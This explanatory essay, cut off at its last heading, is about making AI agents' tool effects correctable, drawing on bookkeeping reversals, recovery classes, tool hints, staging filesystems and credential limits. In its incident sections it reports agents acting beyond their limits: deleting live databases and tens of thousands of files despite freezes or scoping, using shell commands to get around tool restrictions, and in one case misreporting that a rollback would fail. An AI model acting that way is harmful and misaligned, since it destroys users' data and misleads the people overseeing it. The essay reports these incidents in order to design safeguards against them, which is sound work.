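# Designing AI agents whose actions can be corrected instead of erased

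## How bookkeeping corrects errors, and what this would mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are operations such as database queries, file edits and payments. It uses the result of each step to choose the next. Some tools delete or overwrite data, and agents sometimes call them by mistake. For example, one agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS.

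Bookkeepers often make mistakes, but other people still have to be able to rely on the books, so the profession forbids erasing a wrong entry. Instead, the bookkeeper leaves it where it is and adds entries that cancel it and record the right figure. Italian merchants were already correcting their ledgers this way in the fifteenth century, and some countries now legally forbid alterations that hide the original entry. The method might also suit AI agents if engineers built every tool to add to records and never remove anything from them. How much this would achieve depends on what a bookkeeper's correction fixes.

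### A 540-dollar sale entered as 450

An account is a running total of something a business wants to track, such as the cash it holds or the rent it has paid. Bookkeepers keep two sets of records, which the textbook *Principles of Financial Accounting* calls the journal and the ledger. The journal lists transactions in the order they happen. The ledger has a page for each account, with its current balance. Copying a line from the journal to the ledger is called posting. Every transaction affects at least two accounts. The bookkeeper writes an amount in the left-hand column of one (a debit) and the same amount in the right-hand column of another (a credit). Here "debit" and "credit" mean only "left" and "right". Money received is a debit to the Cash account, and revenue earned is a credit to a revenue account, here Sales. Because each entry has equal debits and credits, the debit balances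 across the whole ledger must add up to the credit balances. If they don't, somebody has made a recording error.

Suppose a shop sells a bicycle for 540 dollars, the customer pays by card, and the bookkeeper types 450. Both sides of the entry carry the same wrong figure, so the books still balance. The study site Achievable distinguishes errors that the balance check catches from errors that it misses, and this is one it misses. The error shows up when someone compares the books with the bank statement and finds 90 dollars more in the bank than in the Cash account. The 90-dollar gap suggests that two digits were swapped, because swapping neighbouring digits *a* and *b* changes a number by 9 × (*a* − *b*), times some power of ten, which is always divisible by nine. When two amounts disagree, AccountingCoach, an online bookkeeping course, suggests first checking whether the difference divides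 evenly by nine.

The bookkeeper now leaves the 450 alone and adds two entries. With both accounts starting from zero, the books run as follows.

| Entry | Debit | Credit | Cash balance afterwards | Sales balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The sale as typed | Cash 450 | Sales 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 2. Reversal of entry 1 | Sales 450 | Cash 450 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The sale as it happened | Cash 540 | Sales 540 | 540 | 540 |

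The balances end up where they would have been without the mistake, and all three entries stay on the books. An auditor reading the journal a year later can see what the shop first recorded, when someone noticed the mistake, and how they corrected it.

Real procedures are similar. Northwestern University's *NUFinancials Correcting a Posted Internal Sales Journal (ISJ)* tells the seller to find the original entry, reverse the signs of its amounts in a new one, and then record the sale again. The reversal must carry the original's identification number and a written reason, and approvers review it before it takes effect. Without the number, a later reader would find a minus 450 and have to guess which sale it belonged to.

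CliffsNotes' *Correcting Entries* allows a shorter method, in which a single entry makes up the difference between the wrong entry and the right one. For the bicycle, that would be 90 dollars to Cash and 90 to Sales. The final balances are the same, but Northwestern forbids netting the amounts, even when the reversal and the correction share one journal. The Texas Comptroller's *Steps to Enter a Journal Voucher*, a training page for users of the state's accounting system, requires two transactions for every correction. The stricter rule seems the better model for a machine-kept log. No 90-dollar sale took place, so a reader who finds that entry has to work out what the mistake was, whereas the longer form shows both the wrong figure and the right one.

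Correcting an entry by reversal has the side effect of inflating the account's totals. After the three entries, the Cash account shows 990 dollars of debits and 450 of credits. The balance of 540 is right, but anyone who adds up only the debits will think that the shop took in 990. SAP's *Configuring Document Reversal*, course material from the business-software company, describes two kinds of reversal for this reason: a standard one, which inflates such totals, and a "negative posting", which resets them. A negative posting in the bicycle example would put minus 450 in the debit column, and the debits would then sum to 540. Anyone who counts an agent's refunds or cancellations from a log can make the same mistake if they don't check which entries are corrections.

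From here on, "reversal" means an entry that cancels a mistaken one. The broader term "correction record" means any new event that cancels or amends the effect of an earlier event while leaving the earlier one in the log. Many textbooks use "reversing entry" differently, for a routine step that involves no error. In the example in *Reversing Entries*, a company owes its staff 2,000 dollars for work done before the end of the year and records that as an expense. On 1 January it reverses the entry, so that on the next payday it can record the whole 5,000-dollar payment as usual and still end up with the right expense for the new year, 3,000 dollars. This step is optional and only makes the payday entry simpler.

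Software engineers know this principle well. Pat Helland wrote in *Immutability Changes Everything*, an ACM Queue article, that "Accountants don't use erasers". He pointed out that ordinary databases already keep a similar record, an append-only transaction log of every change. On this view, the log is the truth, and the tables that people query are a cache of its latest values. Event sourcing applies this view to the design of whole applications, by storing such a log as the authoritative record and computing the current state from it.

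Accounting software has not always corrected errors the way accountants do. ERPNext, a business system from the company Frappe, used to delete the ledger entries of any transaction that a user cancelled. According to *Immutable Ledger*, a page of Frappe's manual, cancelling now posts reverse entries dated to the day of the cancellation. One reason for the change was that a backdated entry forced the system to repost every later one, and could change stock valuations, profits and even the taxes for a period. Users can still cancel a transaction, so businesses have lost no ability they need.

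### Agents, tools and effects

A chatbot's mistake is usually wrong text, which a reader who notices it can ignore, but an agent's mistake is an action. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that this is a difference in kind, because a deleted record, a sent message or a completed payment can have consequences that persist whatever the agent does next. In one of the paper's examples, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the entire database table.

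Here, an "effect" is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, in stored data or in the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that must change course mid-task, distinguishes the agent's context and beliefs from the state of the world. An engineer can always roll back the context by cutting it off at an earlier point, but can only partly roll back the world, depending on the action. For example, deleting a refund from the agent's context does not reverse the payment.

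An agent's action space is the set of operations it can perform with its tools and credentials. This set can be much larger than the list of tools suggests. For example, an agent with a tool for running database commands and an administrator's password can delete a table, even though it has no tool specifically for deleting tables.

A destructive operation removes or overwrites information without keeping what was there before. Deletion is the obvious case, but saving a new address over an old one is also destructive, because the old address is lost.

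One example will serve throughout: a shop's customer-service agent with eight tools.

| Tool | What a call does |
|---|---|
| Read an order | Returns the contents of an order and changes nothing |
| Edit a note | Replaces the text of an internal note about a customer |
| Change an address | Replaces the delivery address in the customer's record |
| Refund | Sends money back to the customer's card |
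| Cancel an order | Marks the order as cancelled and stops the warehouse from shipping it |
| Email a customer | Sends a message to the customer's inbox |
| Delete a customer record | Removes the customer's name, contact details and history |
| Post a public reply | Publishes an answer under a review that anyone can read |

If a developer builds these tools in the simplest way, editing a note, changing an address and deleting a customer record are all destructive. Refunding, emailing and posting a reply are not destructive by the definition above, because they leave every stored fact in place. But an agent could seriously harm the shop with those three alone, so removing destructive operations will solve only part of the problem.

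### Three things that "reversible" can mean

People call an action reversible in three different senses. They may mean that its history survives, so anyone can find out later what happened. They may mean that the shop can restore its stored data to the way it was. Or they may mean that someone can undo the consequence in the world.

The formal definitions do not settle which of these is at stake. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, cites the definition from classical planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal: an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. *Revisable by Design* uses a stricter version, in which each reversible action *a* has a single inverse *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, meaning that performing the action and then its inverse amounts to doing nothing.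 Whether an action meets either definition depends on what counts as part of the state. Suppose the agent changes an address wrongly. Writing the old address back passes both tests if the state is just the shop's database, but fails both if the state includes a parcel already on a van to the wrong street.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for restoration, which means putting the exact earlier state back. The earlier state must be recorded in full, whoever is acting must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They observe that an audit log may meet the first requirement but neither of the others. A careless log doesn't meet even the first. For example, the line "customer 8812 deleted, 14:02" records the deletion but none of the customer's details.

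In the refund example, a customer returns one item worth 54 dollars from an order of 540, and the agent refunds the full 540. The shop keeps a good event log, an append-only list of what happened, in which new entries go at the end and nobody changes old ones. The log has the refund's amount, time and order number. The shop can also restore its own data by setting the order's status back to what it was before the refund. But the customer still has 486 dollars too much. To recover the money, the shop has to charge the card again or ask the customer to return it, and either attempt can fail, since the card may have expired or the customer may refuse. If the attempt succeeds, it counts as a compensating action, which makes up for an earlier effect without restoring the exact earlier state. The customer would still have two puzzling entries on a bank statement, and the shop may have paid fees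 on both.

The comparison with bookkeeping needs the most care here. When the bookkeeper typed 450 for 540, only the books were wrong, so new entries corrected the error completely. After the mistaken refund, the books correctly show that 540 dollars left the shop's account, and posting a reversal before the money comes back would make them false. The mistake is repaired when the customer returns the money, and only then does the bookkeeper have something to enter.

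The email is harder still to correct. If the agent sends one customer's home address and order history to another customer, the log can hold every word of the message and the shop can delete its own copy, but the recipient may have read it within a minute. Waghmare and Sufi treat the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible even where the sender can delete the stored message. *Revisable by Design* is more lenient and lists a sent email among the actions that one can compensate for, by sending a correction. Each view fits some emails. A second message repairs nearly all of the damage from a wrong delivery date, but it can't make the reader forget a stranger's address. Both kinds of email go out through the same tool, so unless the shop can reliably tell them apart before sending, the stricter view is the safer default.

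An append-only log guarantees only that the history survives. Restoring data also requires saved contents and the authority to write them back, and reversing a consequence often requires the cooperation of people outside the organization. The question is whether engineers can build an agent's tools to record every effect permanently and let people correct errors by adding entries, and what else they must put in place for effects that no new entry can repair. They have little experience to go on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, all from 2025 or later. None of the works it examined reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded or what resources it required.

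## Sorting an agent's tools by whether their effects can be undone

Before engineers redesign an agent's tools, they need a list of everything the agent can do, including anything its passwords allow beyond its named tools. For each action, the list should note what recovery would take if the agent did it by mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi offer five recovery classes for the notes. They published the classes in November 2026 with a registry of real tools and a classifier, a program that assigns a class to each call an agent proposes.

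| Class | Name | What recovery takes | What the agent may do by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a limited cost that the shop can know in advance | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
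| R3 | Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort with no known limit | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | No action suffices | Never act alone |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The authority must belong to the "principal", the actor whose powers the class describes. In the shop, this is the account the agent works under. If the shop has a backup but only a database administrator can load it, the class is R3, because recovery depends on another person. R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords, system availability and the physical world.

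A call with several effects is classed by the effect that is hardest to undo, so a tool that saves a note and also emails it to the customer is R4. The agent can't decide to take an R4 action alone, but a person may still authorize it.

The shop needs limits on amounts and permissions as well as recovery classes, because the classes do not measure harm. A mistaken charge of 5,000 dollars may be R2, since the shop can refund it, but the customer could miss a rent payment in the meantime. An email with a typo is R4 but hardly matters.

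### Why one tool can need several classes

Many agents have a tool that runs commands in SQL, the standard language for databases. Depending on the command, it can look up one order or delete the whole orders table. If the tool had a single class, the shop would have to either interrupt every lookup or let deletions through.

Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by its broadest effect, then add rules that lower the class for narrower arguments. The classifier goes through the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or fits no rule, the original class stands. They advise writing each rule to recognize a narrow form that is known to be harmless, because a rule that looks for dangerous words will miss some. Even a command that begins with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data, can delete rows by calling a function stored in the database.

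The classifier returned the expected class in all 738 checks of these rules, which covered 40 tools. But Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that the classifier follows the rules but not whether the rules are right.

A tool that the classifier does not recognize gets R4. This is sensible because giving a harmless tool R4 makes a person answer an unnecessary question, while giving a destructive tool R0 may let the agent destroy something before anyone looks.

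A tool's correct class also depends on where the tool runs. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored a draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers, while a page that saved each change locally recovered its draft in all three. The browsers' settings and the test methods also differed, so Safari itself may not be the cause. Still, "close a tab" has no single correct class, so each classification applies only to one deployment, meaning an installation with its own storage, permissions and backups.

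A deployment can change a class if it records a reason, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure to outsiders. To lower a file edit to R1, for example, it has to declare what it saves before the edit, how it restores the file and how long it keeps the copy. It must also confirm the copy before every call, and if the copy fails, the original class applies again. The classifier checks only the declaration and the confirmation, so the deployment still has to make the copy and find out whether it restores everything.

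### How well the labels hold up

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI applications through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Waghmare and Sufi rated 333 of the tools R0. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. Some of the 115, such as a database tool that overwrites rows, are irreversible only because nobody saves the earlier state, so saving it would make their effects reversible.

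These labels are drafts that the two authors prepared with help from AI. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, including those for every R1 and R2 tool, and left two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence.

| Registry label | Tools in the registry | Tools that Sufi rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
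| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The R1 row matters most because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change things without asking. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi kept one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The disagreement was partly about whether an outsider might have noticed a change. When a change triggers an incidental notification, such as an automatic message that a file has a new version, the class depends only on whether someone can restore the file. A reviewer who also counts the message will pick a higher class. Other differences were about who could carry out the recovery and whether a rating should allow for possible failures.

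Overall, 51% of the ratings matched, but the sample heavily over-represents the small, disputed classes. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises the match to about 74%, or about 60% for the tools that have an effect. None of these figures measures accuracy, because Sufi helped create the classes and approved an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Some proposals were wrong. For example, one rated a browser's search tool R0, although the tool can write its results to a file. An earlier plan to have three people rate the tools did not go ahead.

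A developer should therefore test an R1 label by deliberately making the mistake in a copy of the system and trying to restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi did this for a few file, Git and database tools, and found that restoring an earlier state can erase later work.

### The Model Context Protocol's hints

Servers can already describe their tools in a simpler way. The Model Context Protocol defines four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool:

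- The read-only hint means that the tool does not modify its environment.
- The destructive hint means that the tool may make destructive updates. If a developer sets it to "no", the tool's updates only add things.
- The idempotent hint means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect.
- The open-world hint means that the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does.

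If the server leaves the hints out, the application should assume the least safe value for each of the four. The hints date from March 2025, and the project's published list of changes for the July revision includes no changes to them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Applications mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, according to a March blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. An application might run a read-only tool at once but show a warning before running a destructive one. This works only if the hints are true, and a server's developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore tells applications not to base decisions on hints from servers they do not trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a flag that it could not trust.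 The project compromised by calling every flag a hint and letting each application decide how much weight to give it. The blog post recommends technical barriers, such as sandboxes and network controls, when guarantees are needed.

The hints also describe a tool as a whole, regardless of the arguments in a particular call. *SEP-1862*, a proposal by GitHub user SamMorrowDrums (2025), gives the example of a file-management tool that can both read and delete. Its developer has to mark it as destructive, so users get confirmation requests even for calls that only read a file. The proposal would let an application send the intended arguments to the server first and receive hints for that specific call. It was still a draft in February 2026, and a Model Context Protocol interest group lists hints that change between calls among its open questions.

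Even accurate hints for each call would not cover how to compensate for an effect, who has the authority to do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible. "Destructive" and "additive" describe what happens to data. In the shop, a refund and a public reply would carry identical hints: both change something without destroying data, have a further effect if repeated, and reach outsiders. But the shop can ask for its money back after a refund, whereas it can't take back a reply that people have already read.

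To measure the difference, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other open-world tools became R4. Of the remaining tools, additive ones became R1 and destructive ones became R3. No combination of hints produces R2. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 had a different class under the translated hints than in the registry. The hints were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33.

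In practice, a difference between the hints and the registry matters when it changes whether the agent has to ask for approval. If the agent must ask from R2 upwards, this happened for 61 tools. For 41 of them, the agent would have had to ask under the hints but not under the registry. For the other 20, it would have had to ask under the registry but not under the hints, and ten of those had a read-only hint but were listed in the registry as irreversible. Since the registry's labels are uncertain, these figures do not show whether the hints or the registry are right. But a developer could start by checking those ten tools, because a mistake there would be the most serious.

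### Searching for an inverse when the agent acts

Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning studied reversible actions long before agents had tools like these. In work that *POLAR* cites, planning researchers refined the classical definition of a reversible action. They asked whether the same method of reversal works from every state and, for actions with uncertain outcomes, whether reversal is guaranteed or only possible.

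In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues devised a measure called relative reachability, which Waghmare and Sufi name as a precedent. It compares the current state *s* with a baseline *b*, the state that the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

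The sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S* of possible states. *R*(*b*, *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *b* to *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it cannot. Suppose there are ten possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and deleting a record puts four of them out of reach. Then *d* is 0.4, and the agent's reward falls by a multiple of that. The formula counts only losses, so making new states reachable does not offset them.

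This approach needs a model of all the states and the routes between them, but no hand-written labels. A real shop's database has far too many states to list, and no such model would include what the shop's customers have read.

*POLAR* also searches for a way to undo an action, but only through hand-written relations between tools. Whenever an agent proposes a call that would change something, *POLAR* looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change. It scores each step using the relation and a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, for how confident the relation's author is in it.

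| What the author has declared about the tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | *w* |
| It is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system, such as an email or a delivery | 0 |

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the tested version blocks any call scoring below 0.80. For example, if *w* is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the call goes ahead. With a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and *POLAR* blocks it. Unlike the protocol's hints, this scheme allows for compensation and can check conditions against the current data, but it does not run the reversal to see whether it works.

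The paper tested *POLAR* with six small and mid-sized models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 model-business combinations, including four of the six for the airline. On the shop tasks, five of the six models scored lower with *POLAR*. There, gpt-oss-120B's score dropped from 0.455 to 0.213, while *POLAR* blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items and 103 to exchange them. Customers often have good reason to ask for returns and exchanges, so a gate that blocks them all makes the agent much less useful.

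Even the improvement for the airline may have little to do with finding inverses. One variant in *POLAR* accepted only exact inverses. None of the airline's tools has one, so this variant blocked almost every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Perhaps blocking nearly everything helped because these models so often made changes they should not have. The paper did not measure how much harm the blocking prevented.

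Like the registry, *POLAR* depends on people to describe each tool correctly. If someone declares a tool's inverse but forgets to declare an outside effect, *POLAR* can approve a call it should block.

### The shop agent's eight tools

The table below classifies the shop's tools first in their simplest form, then with a safeguard where one would help.

| Tool | Simplest version | Reason | With a safeguard |
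|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | R0 | It changes nothing | R0 |
| Edit a note | R4 | The old text is gone | R1, if the shop saves the old text before each edit |
| Change an address | R3 | Someone has to ask the customer for the old address | R1, if the shop saves the old address and no parcel has gone to the new one |
| Refund | R3 | The customer has to cooperate to return the money | R2, for small amounts that the shop has agreed to write off |
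| Cancel an order | R3 | The goods go back on sale and may sell out | R2, if the shop holds the goods long enough to reinstate the order |
| Email a customer | R4 | The customer may read it at once | R4 |
| Delete a customer record | R4 | The details are gone | R1, if the shop saves the full record and the agent's account may write it back |
| Post a public reply | R4 | Anyone may read it | R4 |

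In the simplest version, the default policy lets the agent use only one of the eight tools without asking. With the safeguards, it could use four without asking and two more within a budget. Three of the four depend on R1 labels, the kind that did worst in Sufi's review, so the shop should test each restoration before relying on it. The shop may still require a person's approval to delete customer records, because a mistake could do harm before anyone noticed.

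The refund is one of the two hardest cases. Refunds are a standard example of compensation, because a shop that has charged a customer by mistake can return the money without anyone's help. But when the refund itself is the mistake, the shop can't know in advance how hard it will be to recover the money, so R3 fits better than R2. *POLAR* would probably go further and give the refund a score of 0, as it did with returns.

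For small refunds, though, the shop can limit its loss, since it can lose no more on each than it paid out. Waghmare and Sufi allow R2 to leave a limited difference if the principal accepts it. The shop could therefore rate refunds of up to $20 as R2 and write off the mistakes. It would also need a daily cap, because 500 mistaken refunds of $20 total $10,000.

The address change is also hard to classify because the right class depends on something outside the call. The arguments are a customer number and a new address. If no parcel is due to leave, the shop can restore the saved address before anyone outside has acted on the wrong one, so the call is R1. If a van has already left with a parcel for the new address, the carrier has acted on it and recovery depends on the carrier, so the call is R3. A rule based only on the arguments cannot distinguish these cases, but *POLAR* could check a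 condition such as "no parcel has left for this address".

But checking at the moment of the call is not enough, because the parcel may leave an hour later, before anyone notices the mistake. The shop should therefore rate the change R1 only if the customer has no open order, and R3 otherwise. The R1 rating is valid only until the next parcel leaves for the new address. Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for the time limit on undoing an action, and the shop should fill it in here.

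## Replacing delete and overwrite commands with correcting ones

The shop agent's three destructive tools can reach class R1 only if something saves the earlier state before every call. The best place for that step is inside the tool, where no one can forget or skip it. If the tool's code stores the old text and writes the new text in one database transaction, either both happen or neither does.

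Once the tools work this way, the shop can replace the agent's "delete" and "overwrite" commands with the ones a bookkeeper would use. Superseding a record puts a newer version in force and keeps the old one. Archiving takes a record out of everyday use, voiding declares that a document no longer counts, and reversing cancels one numbered entry with another.

| Before | After | Inputs | Recorded event | Available correction |
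|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a note (replaces the text) | Supersede a note | Note number, number of the current version, new text, reason | Version 4 of the note supersedes version 3, with both texts | Reverse the entry, which brings back the text of version 3 as version 5 |
| Change an address (replaces the address) | Supersede an address | Customer number, number of the current version, new address, reason | The old address, the new address and the time of the change | Reverse the entry, and call the carrier if a parcel has already left |
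| Delete a customer record (removes everything) | Archive a customer | Customer number, reason | Customer archived; the full record stays in storage, outside everyday searches | Reverse the entry, which returns the customer to the searches |
| Cancel an order (releases the goods at once) | Void an order | Order number, reason | Order voided; the warehouse holds the goods for 24 hours | Reverse the entry within 24 hours; after that, only if the goods are still in stock |
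| No such tool | Reverse an entry | Entry number, reason | Entry 5107 reverses entry 5102 | Reverse entry 5107 |

Cancelling an order destroys no data, but the 24-hour hold makes a mistaken cancellation much easier to correct. The shop can leave the other four tools unchanged, since renaming the refund, email or public reply tool would not bring back the money or the message. For the same reason, the reversing tool should reject a refund's number.

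The version number keeps the agent from overwriting other people's work. Suppose the agent reads version 3 of a note, and a colleague writes version 4 before the agent finishes. The agent's call still names version 3, so the tool rejects it and the agent has to read the note again. The old tool would have replaced the colleague's text without anyone noticing.

*PROJECTMEM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, already has a superseding operation for design decisions. A developer or agent who records a replacement decision must name the old one, because the software does not infer the link from the wording. The old decision stays unchanged in the log, but it is left out of the summaries that agents read and labeled "superseded" in search results. Hiding the old decision is as important as keeping it, because an agent that finds two contradictory decisions, with no indication of which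 is current, may follow the wrong one.

### Making arbitrary writes recoverable

The shop knows in advance what its agent may change, but a coding agent, which writes and runs software on a developer's computer, can change any file in any way. Nobody can write a correcting tool for every case, so the storage system has to keep each file's earlier state.

In a database, the simplest method is for an administrator to let the agent's account read and insert rows in the table of note versions, but not update or delete them. The database then refuses any command that would alter an existing row, whichever tool or prompt produced it. Each change becomes a new row, and a stored query picks out the newest row for each note. This takes more space and makes queries a little more complicated. These permissions do not restrict the table's owner or an administrator, and a stored function that runs with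 its owner's rights can delete rows for an account that lacks that right. They also do not prevent wrong additions. If an agent inserts a thousand false addresses, the history remains intact, but the shop will ship to those addresses until somebody corrects them.

Cloud storage services such as Amazon S3 offer versioning. Saving a file under an existing name creates a new version, and an ordinary delete only adds a marker that hides the file. Permanently removing an old version takes a separate permission, which the agent should not have. The service charges for every version in full, so a 1-gigabyte video saved 50 times is billed as 50 gigabytes. Companies therefore often set old versions to expire, and a mistake has to be noticed before the version needed to correct it is gone. Versioning also tracks each file separately, so if an agent damages 400 related files, someone has to work out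 which of their versions belong together.

Copy-on-write storage saves space by copying only what changes. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes a filesystem for agents with two layers, a read-only original directory and a second layer that receives all writes. The agent sees the two merged, and a user who dislikes the result can discard the second layer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in OverlayFS, the common Linux version of this design. Renaming a file copies its whole contents, however large. And a single layer holds only the combined result of all the agent's commands, so a user can't undo the seventh command and keep the first six. Adding a layer for each command would fix that, but file lookups get slower as the number of layers grows.

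Database branches apply the same idea to a whole database. Neon, which provides databases for Replit's coding platform, creates a branch that shares the existing data and stores only later differences. An agent can try a risky change on the branch while customers keep using the original. Neon typically keeps the history for up to seven days. In another design, the platform takes a snapshot after each change the agent makes. Neon can restore any of these snapshots, often directly onto the production branch, which serves real customers. Restoring production this way also removes any orders customers have placed since the snapshot. A branch isolates only the data, so if the software under test sends real emails, customers will receive them.

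The most cautious method is to stage changes, so that nothing reaches the real files until a person has reviewed it. Zhong and colleagues built a Linux filesystem, YoloFS, that does this for everything the agent can reach. The agent works on a merged view and sees its own changes at once. At the end, the user gets a list of the files the agent created, changed, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes or discards them. The agent can't commit anything itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command did, so it can roll back a mistake before the user sees it.

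This was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a packaging command deleted the source code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rolled back the damage without prompting in eight of the tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal. For example, it judged an installation script that overwrote two configuration files to be "safe and expected". Those changes were still waiting for review, so the user could have rejected them. But the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a reviewer is much more likely to spot a missing file there than among thousands of changes.

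Staging protects files only until the user commits the changes. It also doesn't protect against reads, because discarding the staged changes can't recover a password that a program has already sent to an attacker. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive locations. Staging also delays everyone else, who can't see the new version until the user reviews it. A developer's code can usually wait, but a customer's new address may have to take effect before the next delivery van leaves.

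### Why the limit has to sit in credentials

An agent with no delete tool can still delete files if it has a shell, which runs any command on the computer. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, recommends hiding unsafe tools from the model altogether, because it may otherwise generate arguments for using them or search for exceptions to the rules. This works well for a short list of named tools, but it doesn't remove the commands an agent can run through a shell.

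Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the agent could use the shell to get around the rules on built-in tools. For example, an agent that could not read a file with the reading tool could print it with the shell command `cat`. Many products try to filter commands by their text, but a deletion can be written as `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python. The filters also miss commands whose names don't indicate a deletion, such as a build script that erases a folder.

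Giving the agent a broad access token, a digital key to an online service, has the same effect as giving it a shell. The shop should therefore keep the database password out of the agent's reach. The agent sends its requests to a separate program that runs the tools, and that program's account can only read and insert data. A malicious email may still lead the agent to attempt a deletion, but no account it can use has permission to delete. The backups need a separate account that neither the agent nor the tool program can use.

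Three much-discussed incidents had different outcomes, mostly because of where the second copy was. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the product. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. Lemkin had a freeze on all changes in force, but the agent could still reach the live database. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data by hand. After a mistake, somebody should check the storage directly and not rely on the agent's account of what is left. Replit's chief executive announced the separation of the development and production databases, which is stronger than an instruction because it limits access.

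In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a copy of a Windows project, changing only the copy and not the original (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). The fullest account is *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), on a Russian security news site. The existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear the old one out. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed these links into the original project and deleted what it found there, but left the links in place.

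The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218, by the developer's count, to the live project. The script also damaged the folder where Git, the usual version control system, keeps a project's history. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another server and could not recover the history, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, so the deleted files could not be restored. All of this rests on one Reddit post, which the developer later deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the numbers.

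A rule that let the agent's commands write only inside the copy would have stopped the script at the first junction. Claude Code has a sandbox that can restrict file access this way, but Antipov notes that on Windows it works only with WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and it deleted the current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. Dropbox keeps its own version history, which Cross stresses the agent could not touch. The cause of the deletion is still unknown because neither the model nor how it accessed the files is public.

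The Windows developer also had a version history, but it was in an ordinary folder inside the project, where the script could damage it. A history protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials don't let it write to that history. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 40% of the cases with known outcomes involved some permanent loss, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they undid in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

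### Undo in coding agents

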